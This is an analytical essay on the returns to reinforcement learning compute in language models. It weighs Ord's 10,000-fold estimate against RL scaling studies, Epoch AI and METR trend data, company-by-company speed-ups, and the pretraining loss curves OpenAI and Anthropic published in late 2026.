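RL may still be inefficient for hard, month-long tasks, where a model may not yet have a good approach to prefer. Ord's concern is valid there, because one verdict per million tokens is very little to learn from if the model has to discover something new. But counting bits gives a poor estimate of how much compute RL needs, so only measured curves can support the 10,000-fold figure.

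### RL curves with visible axes

In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI pointed out that the evidence on how RL scales is weak. OpenAI had left the compute axes unlabelled in the first version of its charts, Ord was estimating slopes from a few points, and such trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. Epoch agreed with Ord that when a model can solve a task with more inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding RL. It thought he might even have understated the benefits of inference, because he mostly left out methods such as making many attempts and keeping the best.

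Epoch AI's main objection was that developers have probably become better at RL. When OpenAI trained o1 and o3, RL was still a small part of the total cost, so there was little reason to economize. Since then, companies have developed better and more varied training tasks, and much of their effort has gone beyond maths and coding. Epoch AI cited, for example, research in which a tuned recipe called ScaleRL had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method that DeepSeek introduced. GRPO has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that do better than the group's average.

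Doubling the slope would halve the number of orders of magnitude in Ord's figures. If OpenAI's early recipe lagged as far behind the best one as GRPO lagged behind ScaleRL, his 10,000 would become 100 and his 1,000,000 would become 1,000. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its recipe was that far behind, and Epoch AI noted that the ScaleRL comparison used much less compute than o1 and o3 did.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, developed ScaleRL in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights that practised maths problems. They tried out design choices in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, tested the combined recipe by removing one choice at a time in runs of 16,000, and finished with a run of 100,000. DeepSeek used the same number of GPU-hours, on older chips, for the RL of its much larger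 R1-Zero. To measure progress, they set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and checked 16 answers to each. They then fitted this S-curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest. M was about 10,900 GPU-hours, B was 1.7, and the ceiling was 64.5%. With those values, the model had made about 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. That doubling of compute therefore added only about 5% of the possible gain.

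This result supports Epoch AI's position, because the recipe mattered a great deal. GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers hit the length limit before the model had finished. But the result shows that an RL run levels off, so extending a straight line, as Ord did, can make RL look better than it is at large amounts of compute. Khatri and colleagues also found that a power law fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted an eventual score of 100%, while the real run was levelling off near 65%.

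The ceiling isn't fixed, however. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, though M rose more than fourfold. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a ceiling of 71% and overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that the returns to RL depend heavily on the starting model.

### Scaling laws of 2026

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, tested that dependence directly. Varying both pretraining and RL is too expensive with large language models, so they used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, taught them to write out possible lines of play before choosing a move, and ran RL on puzzles, rewarding the model only if every move was right. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

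Within the range tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a constant number of points, as in Ord's charts. But models that had seen more pretraining data gained more from each tenfold increase, and the correlation between this gain and the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Models with a lower pretraining loss also scored higher after the same amount of RL. A smaller experiment, with a 1-billion-weight language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, showed the same pattern.

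Pretraining makes RL more productive, so it is awkward to ask how much RL would replace a given amount of pretraining. Better pretraining should also make the RL curve steeper. Shen and colleagues also estimated that the best share of compute for RL rose as the total budget grew, from about 20% when the best model had 50 million weights to 28% when it had 680 million. Their largest simulated budget was about 10,000 times smaller than the compute that Ord gives for pretraining a leading model, so the percentages are weak evidence of what companies should spend today. The rise is still interesting, because RL's share would have fallen if its returns were hopeless.

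In their experiments, RL steadily raised the score for a single attempt, but for larger models it barely changed the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts, and more pretraining often helped more. On easy puzzles RL mostly reinforced correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles it sometimes reinforced correct moves that had been extremely unlikely, but it also reinforced wrong ones.

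Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to 200 steps of RL, and the two were nearly indistinguishable over that range. They then trained to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Maths scores stayed close to the predictions, while coding and planning were less predictable. The model trained only on maths kept to the straight line, but the one trained on maths and coding began to level off. A good fit over a limited range therefore doesn't show whether a plateau is coming, even at twice the compute, and Ord's conversion to a GPT-level jump covers a factor of a million.

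The most relevant evidence from a large company is Meta's report on Muse Spark, in which the share of problems solved rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of RL steps, both for single attempts and for the best of 16. The model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen in training. Meta correctly presents this as predictable scaling, but it is also the diminishing return that Ord describes. Meta's chart plots steps rather than compute, so if attempts get longer during training, the later gains take more compute than the chart suggests.

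Industry analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) are more optimistic. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, they wrote that major gains were coming from the rapid growth in RL compute and that the leading companies were intent on scaling it further. This is consistent with Ord's estimate, because he expected RL to deliver gains while it used little compute relative to pretraining. Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size and training settings follow predictable power laws as compute grows, so developers may be able to use small RL runs to plan large ones.

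### Getting more from each attempt

If the weakness of RL is that one verdict follows thousands of tokens, a developer can make the attempts more informative, or provide feedback along the way. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) does the former with a method called NudgeRL. It generates short strategy hints once, before training, and uses them to steer the model's attempts towards different approaches. The experiments compared it with GRPO on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights:

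| Method | Training tokens | Gain over the base model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 8 attempts per problem | 10.8 million | 5.2 points |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 22.0 million | 6.8 points |
| GRPO, 32 attempts | 44.7 million | 8.5 points |
| GRPO, 64 attempts | 87.6 million | 4.9 points |
| NudgeRL | 9.0 million | 8.7 points |

The GRPO rows show, on a small scale, the problem Ord describes. Each doubling of the tokens adds about 1.6 points, except the last, which makes the result worse. NudgeRL scores slightly higher than the best GRPO run with a fifth of the tokens. That saving is useful, but it was measured on one small model and is only 0.7 of an order of magnitude.

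*Bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site, lists some other options. A value function estimates partway through an attempt how it is likely to turn out, which saves the compute needed to finish it. A process reward model gives credit for sound reasoning even when the final answer is wrong. A model that plays against an opponent of similar strength wins about half the time, and a win or loss gives the most information when both are equally likely.

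The largest reported compute savings come from on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a student model copies answers written by a stronger teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer, and the teacher's probabilities show at every token how the student should have continued. *Learning to Foresee* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to this constant feedback, compared with RL's single reward at the end. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reached 74.4% on the 2024 AIME, while RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6%. The guide also reports that the method needs 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than GRPO to reach the same reasoning performance, and 50 to 100 times less compute once shorter answers and smaller batches are counted.

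A hundredfold saving would cancel two of the four orders of magnitude in Ord's estimate, but the teacher must already have the ability, and somebody had to train the teacher, probably with RL. Distillation therefore greatly reduces the compute needed to give another model an existing ability, but does less to reduce the compute needed to reach a new one. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) tries to overcome this limit by extrapolating from the teacher's signal, so that the student can end up better than the teacher.

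## Was the gain from reinforcement learning a one-time lift?

A developer that needs 10,000 times as much RL compute for a given gain can provide that increase if it starts from almost none. Companies were in that position in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. If their RL compute has since grown too large for another such increase, the fast progress of the past two years was partly a one-time benefit.

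### The bill for each tenfold step

Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and stays there while a developer keeps multiplying its RL compute by ten:

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase over the row above | RL's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 50% |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 91% |

On Ord's reading of OpenAI's o1 chart, each tenfold increase in RL compute adds roughly 16 points on the AIME, but each successive increase adds much more to total training compute. A tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 1 + 9s, where s is RL's share of the total before the increase. The early increases added little to the total because s was close to zero.

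This counts only the compute for training one model. A company also uses compute for experiments and for serving its users, so a 5.5-fold increase here is a much smaller increase in its total compute budget. Companies can also pretrain once and run RL several times. In a reply to Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, a commenter reads a chart from Anthropic as confirming that two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Mythos 5, share one pretraining run. If so, the second model needed additional compute only for its RL. Reusing a pretraining run reduces the compute needed for each release, but RL overtakes pretraining sooner in the combined total.

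### Where developers stood in 2025

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising that spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek's figures fit that description. The company reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, and later disclosed that turning it into R1 took 147,000, about 5% as many.

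Open-weight developers (those that publish their models' weights) scaled up RL slowly from there. MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported in June 2025 that the RL for its M1 model used 512 GPUs for three weeks, or about 258,000 GPU-hours, at a rental cost of roughly $535,000. In December 2025 DeepSeek reported that the post-training budget for DeepSeek-V3.2 exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost. Post-training includes some work besides RL, so the RL alone cost somewhere around 10% of pretraining.

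xAI was much further along. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which the model's RL compute was about as large as its pretraining compute, ten times what the reasoning version of Grok 3 had received. The chart was a launch slide without numbers on its axis, from a company that was advertising the scale of its computing. Taken at face value, it puts Grok 4 at 1, where the cheap steps end.

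Epoch AI had predicted this in *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025. It noted that OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3 in only months. If developers kept up that pace, Epoch AI forecast, RL compute would reach the limit set by total training compute as early as 2026. It would then grow about fourfold a year, the same rate as the largest training runs.

That would be a severe slowdown. Tenfold growth every five months adds 2.4 orders of magnitude a year (about 250-fold), while fourfold annual growth adds 0.6. At Ord's 16 points per order of magnitude, RL's yearly contribution on a test like the AIME would fall from about 40 points to 10.

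The slowdown need not start as soon as RL compute matches pretraining compute, though. If a developer starts with 1 unit of each and its total compute grows fourfold a year, from 2 to 8 to 32, it can hold pretraining constant and raise RL from 1 to 7 units in the first year (sevenfold) and from 7 to 31 in the second (4.4-fold). A developer with the same pretraining and growth rate that starts with 0.1 units of RL can raise it 34-fold in the first year. On the published figures, the period when RL could grow much faster than total compute ended at different times for different companies, and for DeepSeek it may have lasted well into 2026.

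### The trend break of 2024

Progress sped up when companies began scaling RL. Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the record scores on its capabilities index, using data up to 1 September 2026. The record rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year for reasoning models. Reasoning also brought an initial jump of nearly 5 points. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the line for reasoning models is at 137.3, compared with 132.6 for models without reasoning.

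METR's time horizons show a similar pattern. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, or 3.3-fold a year. By early 2026, with longer tasks in the test and more models measured, the horizon for recent models was doubling about every 3.5 months, or nearly 11-fold a year. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* thought the data were consistent with the trend changing as late as mid-2024, and suggested RL on checkable tasks as the best candidate for the cause.

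Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had really sped up, since a kink in a chart can be an accident of a few data points. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated this. On the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks, the best predictor was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line was two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not what shape the increase took.

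The test found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, where a single straight line fitted the scores best. WeirdML asks a model to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts to submit a working program and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their RL at such constrained conditions, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate depend heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answer. One would expect this if RL caused the speed-up, but developers also began using more inference compute in the same few months, and Epoch AI could not separate the two effects.

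Even if this faster growth had stopped in June 2026, it would have left a large permanent gain. By then the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line, extended to the same date, would have reached about 144. The 18-point difference equals nearly three years of progress at the old rate.

### What happened after GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, a month after the Grok 4 chart. If the cheap gains had ended around then, the index should have bent back towards 6 points a year. These rates come from the endpoints of each stretch in Epoch AI's data:

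| Models compared | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Public record, o1-mini to GPT-5 | September 2024 to August 2025 | 14.8 |
| Public record, GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 14.9 |
| OpenAI's standard models, o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI's standard models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12.0 |

Growth in the record score did not slow in the ten months after GPT-5. At 6 points a year, the record would have reached about 155 by June 2026, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

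However, rising inference compute may explain some of the new records. Four of the six records between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 belong to OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use more inference compute on each answer, and the Pro version's advantage grew from 0.3 points with GPT-5 to 3 points with GPT-5.5. Even without the Pro versions, OpenAI's pace is the same before and after GPT-5, as the last two rows of the table show. Individual scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way, which puts OpenAI's later pace between 9 and 16 points a year. The data therefore rule out a return to the old trend, but not a modest slowdown. They also don't show how much compute the standard models use, which may have risen too if newer models write longer answers.

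No public model in the data beat Claude Fable 5 between June and the start of September. From GPT-5 to 1 September, the record rose at just under 12 points a year. A summer without a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown, though it's what the start of one would look like.

The time horizons are harder to interpret. METR measured GPT-5 at a little over two hours. On the 7-month trend, the best models would have reached the 16-hour limit of METR's older tasks only in spring 2027, but those tasks were already too short for them in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that agents would have horizons of over 100 hours by the end of the year on software tasks like METR's, if anyone could measure them. The employee also questioned whether time horizons still make sense for work that takes weeks, because people can divide such work among a team.

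METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds four times out of five. It had long grown in step with the 50% horizon, but by early 2026 some readers of METR's charts thought that the 80% horizon had returned to its earlier growth rate after o3, while the 50% horizon kept its faster pace. If they are right, RL was still lengthening the tasks models could do half the time faster than the tasks they could do reliably. The observation is based on a handful of models, several of them near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

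The forecast that the gains would end early was therefore wrong for the first year, at least on these measures. Ord expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, so his forecast can't be tested yet. After GPT-5's release, a commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* thought that the faster doubling already reflected the easy RL gains in coding and fast growth in inference. The commenter therefore expected the faster trend to continue but not to speed up again.

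### One speed-up per company

The industry's record combines companies that may have scaled up RL at different times. In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separated them in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. There, nostalgebraist argued that the 2024 acceleration was really an acceleration at OpenAI, which set most of the records at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also suddenly doubled, with roughly straight lines before and after. Each company had sped up once, and Anthropic's speed-up had carried it to the front.

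Endpoints from Epoch AI's data broadly agree:

| Company | Earlier stretch | Points per year | Later stretch | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 5.8 | o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 22.4 |

OpenAI's pace rose 2.4-fold and Anthropic's 1.7-fold. Anthropic's figure is sensitive to the choice of endpoint. Ending its later stretch at Claude Opus 5, which was released six weeks after Fable 5 and scored slightly lower, cuts the later pace from 22.4 to 18. Progress in its earlier stretch was also somewhat uneven. The index rose 15 points in the year to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, and only 5 in the next seven months.

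DeepSeek may be a third case. Its best score rose by about 8 points a year between R1 in January 2025 and V3.2 in December 2025, then by more than 12 a year up to August 2026. One would expect this acceleration from a company that was still at 0.1 when xAI was at 1, though better pretraining or distillation could also explain it.

Nostalgebraist suggests that the Anthropic break was the speed-up from large-scale RL, arriving later than at OpenAI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main support for a rival explanation, that AI had begun to do a large part of Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October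 2025 the scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not account for it.

That last finding is weaker evidence against RL as the cause than it seems, because scaling up RL from a low base can produce a gain without unusual growth in total training compute. A company that raises RL from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute adds 9% to its total training compute, and it may gain as much as it would from a later step that multiplies the total several times. However, METR saw Anthropic's separate compute figures for pretraining and RL and still credited AI with most of the current speed-up. Outsiders cannot check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

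METR's own account is consistent with both explanations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR thought factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025, when the break occurred. The estimated speed-up also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic was catching up, since a company that is closing a gap speeds up more than the industry as a whole. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, lists catch-up and a one-off increase in compute among the possible explanations. He judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

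Matheus Popst pointed out in a comment on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that the index accelerated in 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools were good enough to help researchers much. Something other than AI assistance therefore doubled the industry's pace once. Popst suggested that it was the scaling of expensive methods from very low starting points.

Supporters of the AI explanation respond with evidence of how much work the tools now do. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that figure, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as compact as the old. Kwa was giving a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree.

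OpenAI's figures are a useful check because its researchers have comparable tools. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) cites OpenAI's own report, in which researchers' use of coding tools has risen about 900% since July and code per contributor has risen roughly eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI help had doubled Anthropic's pace, something similar should have happened at OpenAI. The levelling off could instead mean that chips limit the number of experiments, in which case the tools might be helping researchers choose better ones. But OpenAI's standard models gained about 12 points a year both before and after GPT-5, and their record up to July 2026, which includes no GPT-6 models, shows no sign of a second acceleration.

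A large model can also produce a break in the trend by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, with the same pace before and after. He says this reading no longer works when unreleased models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. Such a jump would be a one-time lift from a bigger model, separate from both RL and AI assistance.

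### What each account predicts

If the gains came from scaling RL up from a low base, each company should slow down once its RL spending can no longer grow faster than its whole training budget. The index's growth would fall back towards 6 points a year and the horizon's doubling time would lengthen towards 7 months, first at OpenAI and roughly a year later at Anthropic. OpenAI's steady pace through July 2026 counts against this explanation, unless it was still spending much less on RL than on pretraining when GPT-5 came out. Better RL methods or renewed gains from pretraining could also have delayed the slowdown. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI had fixed its pretraining by March 2026.

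Nostalgebraist's pattern is compatible with a less gloomy future in which each company speeds up once and then keeps its new pace, but it doesn't explain why that pace would last. On Ord's curves, steady gains from RL need exponentially growing compute, and once a company's RL compute is no longer small, that growth shows up in full in its costs.

The AI-assistance account predicts further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold increase in research labour, because researchers also need chips for experiments and algorithms are only one source of progress. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so AI's contribution must keep growing to hold the doubled pace, and Cotra estimates that the increase needed by now is perhaps tenfold. As models improve, AI's contribution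 could grow faster than that and compound. On this reasoning, a straight trend line after the break is consistent with AI assistance, because maintaining a steady pace already takes more and more help.

The newest figures are not yet enough to tell which explanation is right. In early December 2026 Anthropic mentioned an internal model with an AECI score of 186.3. Lifland compared this with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. Someone calculated in reply that a successor to Claude Opus 5.5 arriving at the recent pace would have scored about 185 in mid-November, so the internal model is on trend. At the 29 points a year shown in METR's chart, the gap between the internal and public models is just under three months of progress. Two more quarters at that rate would be hard to reconcile with a lift from a low base that began in late 2025 and was due to fade within about a year.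 Faster progress at both Anthropic and OpenAI would favour AI assistance as the explanation, particularly if OpenAI's RL compute had stopped growing faster than its total budget.

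## Did pretraining stop delivering gains?

Ord's argument needs the premise that pretraining had stalled, because otherwise pretraining could keep delivering gains even if RL gave the industry only a one-time lift. In 2025 outsiders could only guess whether it had, because companies kept their pretraining loss secret. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in late 2026. OpenAI's loss had barely moved for almost three years, and then it began falling about seven times faster. Anthropic's had kept falling for most of that time.

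### Why people thought pretraining had stalled

The belief that pretraining had stopped delivering gains took hold in late 2024, when two large models failed to appear, Orion, which OpenAI had trained, and Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that a company with a dramatically better model would sell it, even at a very high price. OpenAI had just introduced a $200-a-month subscription, so it clearly thought some customers would pay. The newsletter concluded that the big models probably weren't much better than existing ones. It also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who predicted that pretraining as people knew it would "unquestionably end".

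OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 to a cool reception. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

Some of the disappointment with GPT-4.5 came from expecting too much. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects remarks by the team that built the model, who treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase in compute, so GPT-4.5's tenfold increase was half a step. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used the past relationship between pretraining compute and benchmark scores to estimate how well the model should have done. A second estimate, which started from GPT-4 and assumed that developers get four times as much out of the same compute each year, gave very similar results. According to TBPN Digest's *Pre-training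 isn't dead* (2025), a summary of tmychow's piece, GPT-4.5 performed roughly as predicted, a little better in some areas and a little worse in others.

A model can perform as well as scaling trends predict and still be a bad investment. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on the training that followed. With the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024, OpenAI could have reached the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Companies therefore had a good reason to skip very large pretraining runs even if those runs still improved models. That reason weakens as RL budgets grow, and Epoch AI expected that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably use at least as much training compute as GPT-4.5.

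### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most of modern AI harnesses an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor on a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress on the predictor. Pachocki measures this progress by log-perplexity, another name for the pretraining loss.

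Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to every token in the test text in this way. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

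The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase. A model can score well on text it saw in training by remembering it, so companies need text it hasn't seen, and OpenAI knows that its internal code isn't on the web. The GPT-4.5 team called the codebase their best such test, and Lockwood records their joke that a model is its "monorepo loss", after the single repository that holds the company's code.

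The first two figures below are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The rest are from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report that covers data from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean).

| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
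| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these data, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a speed-up of four to ten times. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than five years to get from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it took 21 months.

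Under Ord's rule that loss scales as compute to the power of about -0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 11%. GPT-4.5 had about ten times GPT-4's compute, but its loss was less than 4% lower, so it looks worse on loss than it did in the benchmark comparison. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra the loss fell by 13%, which by the rule would take about 17 times as much compute, or the same compute used 17 times as efficiently. These conversions are rough because nobody fitted the rule to OpenAI's code, but they are consistent with the idea that something was wrong with OpenAI's pretraining in 2024 and that the company later fixed it.

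Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out how little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and dates the recovery to GPT-5.3. On that reading, Ord was right about OpenAI when he wrote, because almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining. The exception was the extra size of GPT-4.5.

### Could the break be an artefact?

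Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from the way the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

One known problem is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, the model has to predict more text at a time, and its loss per token rises even if it predicts the text as well as before. In that case, the chart would understate progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o unless it were corrected. This might make the flat years look flatter than they were, but it can't explain a fall that began almost two years after the switch.

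A more serious concern is that the test text is code. Raschka expects that some pretraining gains come from unglamorous decisions, such as how much code to put in the training mix. A developer that adds more code will probably get a lower loss on a code test without improving equally in law or history. Reassuringly, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* related open-weight models' losses to their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and got similar results whether loss was measured on code, web pages or miscellaneous training text, though this doesn't show what OpenAI put into its own mix.

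### Anthropic's steadier curve

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's loss since its first model, measured on Anthropic's own data:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
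| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Best internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss figures are about a third of OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean its models are better predictors, because the two companies use different test texts and units. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview to the best internal model, roughly twice as fast. The speed-up depends on including the internal models. If the later stretch ends at Claude Opus 5.5 instead, the rate is only 0.017 a year, but Opus is a poor endpoint because it is a smaller model than Mythos.

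METR reached a similar view in an update to its analysis. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. If pretraining had reached a general limit in 2024, such as a shortage of good text, both companies should have hit it.

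Kaplan warns against reading too much into any single loss figure. A developer can raise its loss at almost no commercial cost and without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how it reduces the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at the end of training. Kaplan worries that companies would do this to stay within an agreed limit on loss, which Pachocki had proposed. No limit existed when the companies trained these models, so they had little reason to manipulate their loss figures, but ordinary changes in training could still shift the curve slightly.

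The size of Anthropic's training runs may matter more for costs than the curve itself. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that most Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. Laws in California and New York use that figure to define a frontier model. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, and thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations. But he adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic training data and RL use a lot of it. So Anthropic's pretraining gains in 2026 did not depend on ever larger individual runs, but they may have depended on growth in the company's total compute.

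### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's main argument is that loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic scored on AECI, its version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the same scores as 机器之心:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
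| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The exact scores depend a little on whose index one uses. On Epoch AI's public version, o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1.

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI roughly equates five points with a doubling of the time horizon, so the gap corresponds to tasks about 20 times as long. Better pretraining can't explain much of this, so most of the gain must come from RL, longer answers, and whatever else OpenAI changed after pretraining. The comparison shows how much RL and longer answers achieve together on a nearly unchanged pretrained model, but it can't separate their effects any better than Ord's calculation did, because o3 had both.

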